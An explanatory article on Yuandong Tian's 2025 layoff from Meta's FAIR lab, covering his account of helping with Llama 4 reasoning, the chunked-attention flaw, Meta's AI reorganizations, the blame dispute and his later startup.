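# Yuandong Tian's 2025 departure from Meta: the Llama 4 assignment, the October layoffs and what he did next

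## Tian, FAIR and Meta's reorganization of its AI teams in 2025

Yuandong Tian is a computer scientist who spent about a decade at Meta. He was a research director in its Fundamental AI Research lab, FAIR, until Meta laid him off on 22 October 2025, when it cut about 600 jobs across its AI division. Earlier that year, by his account, Meta had moved his team onto Llama 4, a family of language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that the company released in April 2025 to a poor reception. The layoff started a public argument about who was to blame for the model, and Tian later co-founded an AI company. Understanding these events requires knowing how Meta organized its AI teams, which it did differently several times in 2025.

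### Tian's work before 2025

Tian received a doctorate in robotics from Carnegie Mellon University in 2013, with a thesis on estimating how an image has been warped, and then worked on Google's self-driving cars until 2014. His homepage gives those dates but not the date he joined Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021), on which published accounts differ. The best evidence is probably Synced's *Ready, Set, Go! Meet Yuandong Tian* (2017), a profile that drew on an interview with him. It says he joined in 2015 and, by May of that year, had asked an intern to help him build a program for the board game Go.

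The best Go programs at the time were only as good as a strong amateur. Tian and the intern, Yan Zhu, trained a neural network to pick a few plausible moves in any position. Tian later added Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries many continuations of the game and favors the moves that turn out well. An upgraded version of their program, DarkForest, came second at a computer Go tournament in Tokyo in 2016. That March, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which was stronger than every other program, beat the champion Lee Sedol.

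Tian kept working on Go, and in 2019 he and his colleagues published ELF OpenGo, an open reimplementation of AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learns by playing against itself. This method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to a reward. The team trained ELF OpenGo for nine days on 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing). Running on a single GPU, it won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals.

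Besides games, Tian worked on theory. Engineers train a neural network by gradient descent, adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, a little at a time in whatever direction reduces its errors. It is still largely unclear why such a simple method works so well, and Tian told Synced that he might spend his whole life on the question "for nothing". A paper he wrote with Xinlei Chen and Surya Ganguli on how networks learn from unlabeled data earned an honorable mention at ICML, one of the field's main conferences, in 2021.

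From 2023 Tian's papers focused heavily on language models, including how to train them with less memory, run them over very long texts and get them to reason. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, for example, Shibo Hao, Tian and colleagues had a model work through intermediate steps using its internal numbers instead of written words. So by the start of 2025 he had experience in both reinforcement learning and reasoning, the two skills most in demand at companies trying to build reasoning models.

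### FAIR, GenAI and the Llama models

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next, piece by piece, which lets it answer questions and write code. In pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters until it predicts well. Post-training then shapes how the model answers and reasons, partly with examples that people have written and partly with reinforcement learning, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to math problems.

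Every stage uses compute, or processing power, which in practice means time on thousands of GPUs. A company must divide a limited supply among its teams. In November 2025, Tian told the video channel Silicon Valley 101 that limited compute had caused conflicts inside Meta once language models became the industry's main focus, according to The Star's *Meta Platforms’ AI lay-offs triggered by resource competition, says ex-researcher* (2025).

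FAIR is the older of the two organizations discussed here. Yann LeCun, who later won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, joined Facebook in December 2013 as the lab's founding director (Fortune, 2025). He stepped down as director in 2018 but stayed on as chief AI scientist. Joelle Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University in Montreal, began running the lab in 2023. FAIR did open research, publishing papers and giving away code that much of the field came to depend on. The Decoder credits the lab with PyTorch, a software library that many researchers use to build neural networks, as well as the image model SAM and the first Llama.

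GenAI was a product organization that took over the Llama line from Llama 2 onward and built the models that ran Meta's AI assistant. Its work was also open, in that Meta released the core components of Llama for others to use and modify, but the two groups did different kinds of work. A FAIR researcher could spend years studying why gradient descent works and be expected to produce a paper, whereas GenAI had to deliver a working model that compared well with those of OpenAI and Google. On his homepage, Tian calls himself a former research scientist director at FAIR and lists his co-leadership of Llama 4 reasoning separately, under "his stay in Meta GenAI".

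### April to August 2025

The first change of the year was Pineau's departure from FAIR. Fortune (2025) reported on 2 April that she was stepping down, with no replacement announced. Her last day was to be 30 May. She had been the public face of Meta's open approach to AI, and she left while the company was focused on releasing Llama 4.

Three days before she was due to go, Meta split its product side. Chris Cox, the chief product officer, set out the new structure in a memo that reporters saw for Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). An AI products team under Connor Hayes would look after the Meta AI assistant and the AI features inside Meta's apps. A unit called AGI Foundations, under Ahmad Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel, would build the Llama models and work on reasoning. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most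 kinds of mental work.)

Al-Dahle had led GenAI and Frenkel had been one of its vice presidents, so PYMNTS's *Meta Reorganizes GenAI Team to Accelerate Product Rollouts* describes the change as a split of GenAI in two. FAIR stayed mostly the same but lost one multimedia team to the new structure. Meta planned no layoffs at that point, according to The Decoder's *Meta is splitting its AI department into AI Products and AGI Foundations*.

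In June 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a startup that supplies labeled data, which consists of examples that people have tagged or rated for training models. As part of the deal, Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta as chief AI officer.

On 30 June Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told staff that Wang would lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). Nat Friedman, a former head of the code-hosting site GitHub, would co-lead it and take charge of products and applied research. In a memo obtained by Fortune (2025), Zuckerberg wrote that the division "includes all of our foundations, product, and FAIR teams", together with a new lab for the next generation of models. Reuters linked the overhaul to senior staff departures and Llama 4's reception.

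Wang divided MSL into four teams in August. In his memo to staff he argued that Meta had to organize around research, product and infrastructure if it was to take superintelligence seriously. Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* and ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups* both set out the result:

| Team | Leaders | Work |
|---|---|---|
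| TBD Lab | Alexandr Wang | Training Meta's largest models, Llama included |
| FAIR | Rob Fergus and Yann LeCun | Long-term research |
| Products and Applied Research | Nat Friedman | Putting the models into Meta's apps |
| MSL Infrastructure | Aparna Ramani and Amir Frenkel | GPUs, data centers and related systems |

Meta dropped the name AGI Foundations after three months. TBD Lab ("to be determined") was now responsible for the flagship models, and Meta expected to fill the lab's senior positions with hires from Google, Apple and OpenAI, Capital Brief reported. Citing the technology site The Information, Capital Brief also reported that this was Meta's fourth AI restructuring in six months.

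FAIR kept its name and its long-term research brief. After the restructuring, however, LeCun reported to Wang instead of Cox (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Wang therefore led the team that built Meta's frontier models and also oversaw FAIR, with a say over how large it should be.

### The cuts of 22 October

Wang announced the layoffs in a memo to staff. Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025) first reported the memo, and Meta confirmed the cuts the same day. The company was eliminating roughly 600 positions across FAIR, the product teams and the infrastructure teams, but it spared MSL's fourth team, TBD Lab. Axios did not break the cuts down by team, so it is unclear how many were at FAIR.

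All three teams were inside MSL, though the coverage sometimes obscures this. AP's *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025), for example, describes Meta as cutting AI jobs while hiring "for its superintelligence lab", so a reader could easily conclude that the superintelligence division had no cuts and that FAIR was not part of it. The group still hiring was TBD Lab, one of MSL's four teams. Bloomberg, whose reporters reviewed the memo, correctly places the cuts within MSL in *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025).

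Nobody outside Meta seems to have known exactly how many people worked at MSL, so the share who lost their jobs is uncertain. The New York Times' *Meta cuts 600 jobs at AI superintelligence labs* (2025) put the division at around 3,000 people and called the exact number unclear. Buntz (2025), in *Meta cuts 600 AI roles months after reports of $100M+ offers*, reported that just under 3,000 remained afterwards, which would mean that MSL had about 3,600 people before the layoffs and lost one in six. If the Times figure describes the division before the cuts, it lost one in five. At least 318 of the jobs were in Menlo Park, California, where Meta has its headquarters.

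Staff in the United States were to learn by 7 a.m. Pacific time whether they still had a job. Those laid off entered a notice period in which they stayed on the payroll without working, and their employment was to end on 21 November. Buntz reports severance of 16 weeks' pay plus two weeks for each year of service.

Meta also encouraged the affected employees to apply for other jobs at the company and expected most of them to find one. Wang called them talented and wrote that other parts of Meta needed their skills. By this account, the layoffs were largely a redeployment, but Meta's expectation is not evidence of how many people it later rehired.

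Officially, the layoffs were meant to speed up decisions. Wang wrote that a smaller team would need "fewer conversations" to reach a decision, and that each remaining person would be "more load-bearing", with wider scope and more influence. Axios reported that Meta's leadership had concluded that its established AI efforts were too bureaucratic, and that Zuckerberg had grown worried some months earlier that they were not producing breakthroughs or better performance.

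Meta did not present the layoffs of 600 people as a way to save money, and their salaries were small next to its other spending. Fortune (2025) put Meta's promised investment for 2025 at up to $72 billion, and over the summer the company had reportedly offered a few recruits pay packages worth $100 million or more for a single year.

Wang's reasoning partly fits the decision to spare TBD Lab. The lab had only "a few dozen" researchers and engineers, according to Capacity's *Meta slashes 600 jobs in AI division* (2025), so it was already the kind of small group he said he wanted. But it was also his own team, and it was still growing. Around the time of the cuts it hired Ananya Kumar, a research scientist from OpenAI, and not long before that Meta had hired Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the AI startup Thinking Machines. A general preference for smaller teams explains why Meta would shrink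 a division of several thousand, but it is a much weaker explanation for laying off a particular researcher at FAIR. The passages of the memo that Axios published contain no criticism of FAIR's work or of anyone's part in Llama 4.

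## What Tian says his team was asked to do on Llama 4

Tian says that near the end of January 2025, Meta asked his team to put its research aside and help with Llama 4, which was then a little over two months from release. He gave this account mainly in an October 2025 interview with the Chinese outlet Tencent Technology and in a year-end essay posted around the turn of 2026 on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Both came after Meta had laid him off and people had begun to argue about who was responsible for the model. He had a reputation to defend, so his technical claims are worth checking against other evidence where it exists.

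### The request in January 2025

Tian describes the job as firefighting. His researchers left their own projects and went to work with GenAI. He writes that heavy pressure from above made it almost impossible to refuse. He does not describe a personal decision by Zuckerberg, though some Chinese tech outlets have told this as a drama with Zuckerberg at its center.

The team worked mainly on reasoning. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and developers train it to do so largely through reinforcement learning (RL), which Tian had worked on since his Go programs. The timing may have been influenced by DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a strong open reasoning model, R1, that same month. *Meta Superintelligence*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025), says that losing the lead in open models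 to DeepSeek was "the real wake-up call" for Meta.

Meta was publicly confident about Llama 4. On 30 January, Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, posted a statement by Zuckerberg from Meta's quarterly earnings report. Zuckerberg said that Llama 4 was making great progress in training, that a small version had finished pre-training, and that "our reasoning models and larger model are looking good too". Meta's goal for Llama 3 had been to catch up with closed models, but it wanted Llama 4 to lead the field.

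The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, since a company can add people to a project that is going well. But Zuckerberg singled out the reasoning models for praise in the same month that, according to Tian, Meta needed researchers from outside the project to rescue it. The executives may have believed the work was going better than it was, or they may have made it sound better to investors. No public evidence shows which.

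The team's work continued for some months after the April release. It is hard to judge from outside because Meta released no language models for about a year after Llama 4, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The public therefore never received a Llama 4 reasoning model to test.

### The payoff table

Tian writes in the essay that before agreeing to help, he drew a two-by-two table of possible rewards, as an RL researcher might. The table covered whether he helped or refused, and whether Llama 4 succeeded or failed.

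Tian's reasoning depended on what would happen if the team helped and Llama 4 failed anyway. He thought they would at least have done their best and would have a clear conscience. If the model succeeded, everyone who had helped would presumably get credit. Refusing looks worse either way, because the team would have either missed out on the success or stood by while the company struggled.

Tian writes that the outcome was a fifth possibility he had left out of his calculation. The team helped, Llama 4 disappointed, and almost nine months after the request Meta laid off Tian and several of the team's members. Strictly speaking, this was still the case in which the team helped and the project failed, but he had misjudged the consequences. He had assumed that the team's effort would count in its favor even if the project went badly, so he had not considered that they might lose their jobs. Wallstreetcn's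 *Meta layoffs follow-up* (2025) paraphrases one of his replies on X as a complaint that Meta discarded him after he had done the dirty work.

The table is probably better evidence of how Tian came to accept the assignment than of a real decision, because he also says he could hardly have refused, and he published the table only after he knew the outcome.

### The work Tian claims for his team

Tian says his team found a problem with chunked attention, a design choice in Llama 4 that limits how far back most of the model's layers can attend. He says the team also made RL more stable on long texts and worked on datasets, evaluation and RL infrastructure.

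This kind of training is hard to keep stable. The reward for an attempt usually depends only on the final answer, so a single score may have to cover thousands of words of reasoning and gives little information about which steps were good. The model also generates its own practice material, so one bad update can produce worse attempts, which lead to more bad updates, and its performance can collapse. Longer texts tend to make this worse.

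Infrastructure matters because attempts vary so much in length. If every GPU has to wait for the longest attempt to finish, much of an expensive cluster sits idle. An asynchronous system avoids this by generating new attempts while other GPUs are still updating the model. Meta built one for Llama 4, and Lockwood quotes the launch post's description of it in *llama 4*. The description doesn't credit any particular team, so it doesn't show how much of the work was Tian's.

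Patel and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that Meta was "very far behind on RL and internal evals". If they were right, the evaluation work by Tian's team was aimed at a real weakness, but Meta still had that weakness three months after the release.

### How chunked attention works

The chunked-attention claim is the easiest of the four to examine, because the design of the released models is public.

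A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets a token use information from the tokens before it. With full attention, the thousandth token can use all 999 earlier ones, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. This growth in computation was a serious problem for Meta, which wanted its smaller model, Scout, to accept up to 10 million tokens at once.

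Chunked attention reduces computation by splitting the text into fixed-length blocks and letting each token draw only on earlier tokens in its own block. The blocks are 8,192 tokens long, according to Hugging Face (2025), which hosts AI models and worked with Meta on the launch. Three of every four layers use chunked attention, and the fourth uses full attention. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists 48 layers by default, so 36 use chunked attention and 12 use full attention.

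For a text of 32,768 tokens, or exactly four blocks, a layer with full attention makes about 537 million comparisons, counting each token's comparison with itself, and a chunked layer makes about 134 million. Over all 48 layers, Llama 4's mix of the two needs around 44% of the comparisons that full attention in every layer would. The saving grows with length, approaching 75% for very long texts.

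The drawback appears at the edges of the blocks. The table shows how many earlier tokens a token can draw on within a single layer. The last column is for sliding-window attention with a window of the same size, an alternative in which the window moves with each token.

| Token | Full attention | Chunked attention | Sliding window |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8,192 | 8,191 | 8,191 | 8,191 |
| 8,193 | 8,192 | 0 | 8,191 |
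| 8,200 | 8,199 | 7 | 8,191 |
| 16,384 | 16,383 | 8,191 | 8,191 |
| 16,385 | 16,384 | 0 | 8,191 |

Token 8,193 starts a new block, so in a chunked layer it can't attend to any earlier token. Thirty-six of the 48 layers therefore can't connect it directly to token 8,192, even if the two are halves of the same word.

Token 8,193 can still draw on all the earlier text in the full-attention layers, and the chunked layers that follow can spread what it picks up to later tokens in its block. But only those 12 full-attention layers can carry information from one block to another, and they lack the rotary position encoding (RoPE) that the chunked layers use to track each token's position. Attention also tends to spread too thinly over very long texts, which Meta tried to correct by rescaling the attention scores in the full-attention layers.

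Reasoning models are especially exposed to the problem because they write so much. If a math question takes up 1,000 tokens and the model writes 20,000 tokens of working, the working crosses two boundaries, the first after about 7,200 tokens. If the model works out that x is 14 at token 8,100 and needs x again at token 8,300, no chunked layer can link the two places, although every layer can link tokens 8,000 apart when no boundary falls between them. A mistake at the boundary can spoil all the steps after it. Such errors would also make RL harder, since fewer long attempts would end in a correct answer that training could reward.

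None of this was obvious to outsiders at launch. Hugging Face suggested thinking of the scheme as a more efficient version of sliding-window attention. vLLM (2025), an open-source project for running language models, listed it among the features that made Llama 4 well suited to long texts. Both descriptions were about efficiency, and a model can process a long text efficiently without reasoning well across it.

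### Behemoth and the question of who found the flaw

The best outside support for Tian's claim concerns Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. Patel and colleagues list chunked attention first among four causes of its failure. They argue that chunked attention created blind spots, especially at block boundaries, and limited the model's reasoning when a chain of thought ran longer than one block. They think the full-attention layers were not enough to make up for this, and that Meta lacked the long-text tests that would have exposed the problem.

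Their article appeared on 11 July 2025, more than three months before the layoffs, so Tian did not invent the flaw afterwards as an excuse. It does not say who first noticed the flaw or when. It also does not name its sources for this part of the story, some of whom could have worked with Tian. The article makes it considerably more likely that the flaw was real, but Tian's claim to have found it still rests on his word.

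Scout and the larger Maverick both shipped with chunked attention, so if Tian's team warned about the design in February or March, Meta did not remove it before launch. Removing it by then would have been difficult, because a model learns to work with its attention pattern during pre-training, and according to Zuckerberg, one version had already finished pre-training in January.

Tian offers another reason for the delay. He says the team building the model was slow to believe the researchers, and that people misread some of the experiments because the programs had bugs. This is generally plausible. Bugs are seldom obvious in a large training run. They usually just change a score, and a team may conclude that a good idea doesn't work or that a real problem doesn't exist. Even a leading lab can be misled in this way. Patel and colleagues describe how OpenAI, while training GPT-4.5, saw promising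 signs that the model was generalizing to code it had never seen. Partway through, the company found that parts of its private test code came from public sources and that the model had memorized them.

Meta has not released the experiments Tian refers to, so outsiders cannot tell whether he is right. But his complaint fits Patel and colleagues' account of how the project was managed. They describe competing lines of research with no leader to choose between them, and design choices that went into the model without proper ablations (tests that change one component at a time to measure its effect). In a project run that way, a warning from newly arrived researchers could easily have been ignored.

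The other two causes on the SemiAnalysis list had little to do with Tian's assignment. One was how Behemoth divided up its work. Like the other Llama 4 models, it was a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialized sub-networks, or experts. Most such models send each token to the experts that suit it best. Behemoth at first did the reverse, selecting the best-suited tokens for each expert, which keeps the experts equally busy during training. This method works badly for generating text, because the model then produces one token at a time and there are very few tokens to select from. Meta switched methods partway through training, and Patel and colleagues believe the result was clearly worse than if it had used the standard method from the start.

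The other cause was data. Meta switched partway through from public collections of web pages to the output of its own web crawler, then struggled to clean the new material and remove duplicates. Both problems arose in pre-training, and a team that arrived in late January to work on reasoning could have done little about either. So even if Tian is right about everything, fixing chunked attention would probably not have saved Behemoth.

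### The release and its reception

Meta released Scout and Maverick on 5 April 2025 and previewed Behemoth, which was still in training. Zuckerberg said Behemoth was "already the highest-performing base model in the world", according to R&D World, a trade publication. In its launch post, Meta reported that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and math benchmarks.

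The most damaging dispute was about LMArena, a leaderboard where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The votes produce a rating similar to those in chess. Meta advertised a score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, which briefly ranked second. That version was different from the one Meta released to the public. It wrote unusually long answers full of emoji, and Meta confirmed that it had customized the model for chat.

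There were also rumors that Meta had trained the models on benchmark questions, which its vice president for generative AI denied. The published scores held up reasonably well. Meta reported 80.5% for Maverick on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and vLLM got between 80.2% and 80.4% when it ran the public model on several kinds of chip. That is good evidence that the released model performed as Meta reported on that test, but it doesn't rule out training on the test questions, because a model that had memorized the answers would score just as well on a second run.

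Ordinary users had mixed results. Willison tried Scout on a text of about 20,000 tokens through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies hosting models, and got repetitive junk. The cause could be chunked attention, since a text of that length crosses two block boundaries, or a fault in the hosting company's setup, and one failed run isn't enough to tell which.

Huang and Palazzolo summed up the general verdict in their headline, *Llama 4's Rocky Debut*. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz went further and placed Meta among the labs "whose pronouncements about model capabilities are not to be trusted". Small (2026) reports in *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as 'Young' and 'Inexperienced'* that LeCun later said Zuckerberg sidelined the whole GenAI organization after the flop. Meta never released Behemoth. Lockwood, citing The New York Times, writes that Meta trained it on 32,000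 GPUs and more than 30 trillion tokens, then abandoned it because it performed poorly.

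## The layoff, the public reaction and the argument over blame

Tian announced his layoff on X on 22 October 2025, the day of the cuts. He wrote that he and several members of his team had lost their jobs, and he invited people to get in touch. Within two days the post had more than three million views, according to Wallstreetcn, and people were arguing about whether the researchers had deserved to be laid off.

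### Tian's posts and the replies

Tian was fairly lighthearted at first. He admitted it was embarrassing to announce a layoff but said he might be the least scared person involved. He told The Paper, a Shanghai news site, that his severance came to eight months' salary. Under Meta's standard terms, someone with ten years at the company gets roughly that much, so he seems to have received neither a special deal nor a penalty.

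He later said more bluntly that the people Meta had laid off were not the ones responsible for the problems. He didn't say who was. He can only have worked with a fraction of the 600 people laid off, so his remark is weak evidence about the whole group. It is more convincing for his own team, which by his account joined Llama 4 too late to influence most of its pre-training.

One X user took the opposite view in a post they have since deleted. The user wrote that more than 600 people at Meta had failed to produce an open reasoning model based on Llama 3, even though DeepSeek had shown how in its R1 paper, and concluded that this was why they all had to go. Tian replied with four question marks and the complaint about dirty work.

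The deleted post was partly right. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released smaller reasoning models, some of them based on Llama. It made them by training existing models on text that R1 generated, and Meta could have done the same once R1 was public. But the comparison omits that DeepSeek had to build R1 first, which was much harder.

The post was much weaker on who was to blame. The 600 people laid off included infrastructure and product staff, and some had only just joined. Zhiwen Jiang, a new graduate who worked on post-training and evaluation for the Meta AI assistant, wrote on X about being laid off after starting on 18 August. SlashGear's *Meta Is Slashing Hundreds Of AI Jobs* reproduces Jiang's post. Jiang joined more than four months after Llama 4's release and so can't have caused its problems.

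Jiang belonged to the same intake as Jiaxun Cui, a researcher Tian had recommended. Cui compared Meta to *Squid Game*, the Korean drama in which contestants die playing children's games, and complained that the company had deactivated the accounts of many new hires with PhDs. Tian reposted this and apologized. He said he had written a letter to help Cui join Meta's RL team, but that Cui never got to do any RL research and was caught up in "endless departmental restructuring". If Cui started with the rest of the intake, the layoff came just over nine weeks later.

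Other companies used the replies to recruit. The official account of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, invited people to join, and so did Yao Shunyu, a researcher linked by rumor to a very large pay package at Tencent. According to Wallstreetcn, countless companies made approaches in the comments. These were not job offers in the usual sense, since a public reply to a post with three million views is cheap advertising and doesn't commit a company to hiring anyone. But they do suggest that working on Llama 4 had not made Tian hard to employ.

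### His earlier plans to leave

Wallstreetcn described Tian in a headline as having been "backstabbed". According to a published summary of his November interview with Silicon Valley 101, he already held a job offer when the layoffs came and had told his superiors that he meant to leave. He reportedly wrote in his year-end essay that he had half hoped Meta would dismiss him. These later statements complicate the impression his earlier posts can give, that Meta used a loyal researcher and then discarded him.

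Both claims need some caution, because a summary can make a passing remark sound like a firm plan, and Tian made the statements after the layoff, when anyone might prefer to appear to have been leaving anyway. Meta does not appear to have confirmed that he gave any notice.

If he did tell his superiors, though, his selection is much less puzzling. A manager who has to cut jobs loses little by choosing someone who is about to resign, however good their work is. Tian also gained, because employees who resign don't normally receive severance. So his layoff may be very weak evidence of how Meta judged his part in Llama 4.

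The essay also becomes harder to interpret, because Tian describes the layoff there as an outcome missing from his payoff table, an odd omission for someone who half wanted to be laid off. He may have started hoping for dismissal only after January, or he may have wanted to leave and still resented how it happened. His plans don't explain what happened to the rest of his team. There is no public sign that the other members intended to leave, and they have the stronger claim to have been treated badly.

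### Smaller teams and scarce compute

Meta's official argument for the cuts, that smaller teams make decisions faster, has some independent support. TechRepublic's *Meta Cuts 600 Jobs in AI Division to Streamline Operations* cites a CNBC report that the AI organization had become large and complex, and industry insiders told Wallstreetcn that it was bloated.

The layoffs of new graduates are harder to reconcile with the official case. Zuckerberg had reportedly been worried about the established AI teams for months, yet Meta hired a group of junior researchers in August and laid off some of them in October. Either the leadership decided on the cuts late, or the people doing the hiring didn't know about them. Either way, the process seems to have been more hurried than Wang's memo implies.

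Tian emphasizes compute in his account. In its headline on the November interview, The Star said that competition for resources had triggered the layoffs, but the article reports Tian describing only conflict over compute before the layoffs, not why Meta made them.

The conflict itself was probably real. CNBC had reported in October, before Tian's interview, that FAIR and the product teams often competed for computing resources. After Llama 4's poor reception, Meta would probably have favored the product teams.

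It is less clear how this would lead to layoffs. Wang oversaw both FAIR and TBD Lab, so he could have moved GPUs from one to the other without laying anyone off. The link may have been indirect. A research team that loses its compute can't run large experiments, so it produces less and becomes harder to defend when cuts come. No public evidence shows that this happened to Tian's team.

Meta's supply of chips was also growing quickly. In July 2025 SemiAnalysis wrote that the company was going "from GPU-poor to GPU-filthy-rich on a per researcher basis". Any company-wide shortage would have been easing by October, but FAIR could still have been short of chips if most of the new capacity went to TBD Lab.

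### Blame for Llama 4

Many observers assumed that the layoffs were a punishment for Llama 4. On the day of the cuts, SiliconANGLE (2025) suggested that Zuckerberg's growing frustration with Meta's progress in AI might have contributed to them, and mentioned the models' tepid reception. This was a reasonable guess, but the article offered no evidence from inside the company.

Llama 4 was part of the reason Meta hired the people who later made the cuts. According to SuanNi's *Alexandr Wang on Meta*, Wang said on the *Core Memory* podcast that the direction Llama 4 had taken was the direct trigger for his move to Meta. If the model had done well, Meta might never have hired Wang or set up MSL, and the October layoffs would probably not have happened in the same form. But this doesn't show that Meta chose people to lay off because they had worked on Llama 4.

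LeCun gave the most direct testimony about blame. In November 2025 he told colleagues that he planned to leave and start his own company, and in January 2026 the Financial Times published an interview with him about Llama 4, Zuckerberg and Wang. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports much of what he said.

Before ChatGPT launched in 2022, LeCun said, he had a free hand at Meta and money was not a concern. Zuckerberg then asked him to develop a language model, and LeCun agreed on the condition that it would be open and free, according to Windows Central's *Former Chief AI Scientist calls Meta's Alexandr Wang "young and inexperienced"*. He attributed the failure of Llama 4 to pressure from Zuckerberg to speed up AI development. He also said the research side had offered "really cool stuff", but the product teams chose safe, proven ideas and so fell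 behind.

LeCun said the benchmark results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests to get better scores. He said Zuckerberg was very upset when this came out, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved in this" and then "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization". LeCun added that many people had left and that many more would.

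Meta had denied part of this long before the interview. When outside testers got worse results than Meta had published in April 2025, some suspected that the company had tested different models from the ones it released. Al-Dahle, then head of GenAI, denied this and blamed differences in how cloud companies were running the models, according to Fast Company's *Yann LeCun*. Meta does not appear to have replied publicly to the interview.

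Other evidence partly supports LeCun. Meta acknowledged using the special chat version of Maverick on LMArena, but vLLM's MMLU-Pro results give no sign that Meta used a different version for that benchmark. It remains unclear whether Meta used different versions for any benchmarks besides LMArena.

LeCun was also not an ideal witness. He has said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he probably learned about the Llama 4 tests from others. He had fallen out with the company over its direction, and his startup, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, is betting on an alternative to language models. But he was a senior executive who knew Zuckerberg well, so he is more credible on Zuckerberg's reaction than on the details of the testing.

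LeCun's account does not by itself explain the cuts at FAIR. He described Zuckerberg as angry with GenAI, and presumably used "sidelining" to mean GenAI's breakup in May 2025 and Wang's arrival soon afterwards. FAIR had not built Llama 4, so most of its staff should have been safe if Meta was punishing people for the model.

Unlike most FAIR researchers, Tian had worked on Llama 4 inside GenAI. He could have been one of the people Zuckerberg lost confidence in, although he joined late and no report links his team to the choice of models for the benchmarks. LeCun did not mention Tian in the published quotations. If blame did play a part in the layoffs, Tian's team had made itself easier to blame by agreeing to help with the model.

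### Control under the new leadership

Others saw the layoffs as a way for Wang to consolidate power. The main evidence for this is that the cuts spared only his own lab. Wallstreetcn wrote that the layoffs reinforced his central position in Meta's AI strategy, and repeated speculation about rivalries at TBD Lab without naming a source.

FAIR had already shown signs of losing its independence. *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor* (Smith, 2025) describes how LeCun came to report to Wang, and how Zuckerberg turned toward deploying language models quickly after Llama 4. Meta also reportedly required FAIR researchers to get TBD Lab's approval before publishing papers. The company had an obvious commercial reason for this, since published ideas can help competitors. But publishing was a large part of a FAIR researcher's job, and the rule let one team in the division hold up another's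 work.

LeCun disliked the new arrangement. He called Wang "young" and "inexperienced", and said that Wang learned fast but had no experience of research or of what would attract or repel a researcher. He considered the new hires "completely LLM-pilled", while he thought language models were a dead end for reaching superintelligence. Staying had become "politically difficult" for him.

Yet LeCun also said that Wang wasn't telling him what to do. This counts against the idea that Wang was directing FAIR's work in detail, although a Turing Award winner could no doubt resist interference more easily than a less famous researcher.

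The choice of whom to lay off also only loosely fits a struggle for control. Some of those who lost their jobs were new graduates who had joined after Wang took over and had no position to defend. A simpler reason for sparing TBD Lab, suggested by CNBC's reporting, is that Zuckerberg wanted to keep the researchers Meta had just recruited at great expense. That would have protected the lab even if Wang had no interest in power.

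These explanations are compatible. Llama 4's failure led Meta to bring in new leaders, who put their own lab first and wanted a smaller organization around it, and FAIR was vulnerable to cuts because its work was slow to reach products. This probably explains the cuts as a whole better than punishment does. If Tian had in fact told his superiors that he was leaving, that may be the main reason Meta chose him. Meta has not published the number of layoffs on each team or the criteria it used, which would settle much of the argument.

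### Meta's AI work in 2026

Meta's later record is mixed. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models, which it described as "small and fast by design" and used to test an architecture and training methods before scaling them up (Fortune, 2026). Later that month it announced about 8,000 job cuts across the company (Nusca, 2026). *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reported that Meta also considered shrinking some teams by as much as 60%, but called off a second wave of layoffs when its AI agents did less than it had hoped. MSL was still attracting well-known researchers in August, when it hired Luke Metz from OpenAI (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*), but Tulloch left TBD Lab in September after waiting for a Muse launch, according to Albergotti (2026, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*). Either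 side of the argument could find support in this record, but it can't establish whether Meta was right to cut Tian's team. Between Llama 4 and Muse, Meta changed its leaders, many of its researchers, its supply of compute and its training methods, so nobody can tell how the new models would have turned out if a few more people from FAIR had stayed.

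## Tian's views on AI research and the company he co-founded

In interviews after leaving Meta, Tian said that the big labs depend too heavily on scale and put too little effort into understanding how their models learn. His complaints about Llama 4 fit this broader view. By May 2026 he was a co-founder of Recursive Superintelligence (Recursive), a startup that aims to have AI do AI research and buys a lot of compute for this.

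### Scaling and data efficiency

A scaling law describes how a model's measured error falls smoothly as its parameters, training data and compute grow. Labs can use it to estimate how good a larger model will be before training it. Tian calls this a "pessimistic future" because steady gains require exponentially more data and compute.

Suppose every tenfold increase in compute cuts a model's error by 10%. A thousand times the compute would still leave 73% of the original error, and halving the original error would take nearly four million times the compute.

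This argument is stronger on cost than on usefulness, since a small drop in error can bring an ability that people will pay a lot for. A scaling law also describes only one way of training, and a better method can reach the same error with fewer resources. Tian wants more research into such methods. *The Coming AI Flood* (2026), a summary of an interview with him, describes the industry as suffering from "path dependency", meaning that labs keep scaling partly because they have already committed to it.

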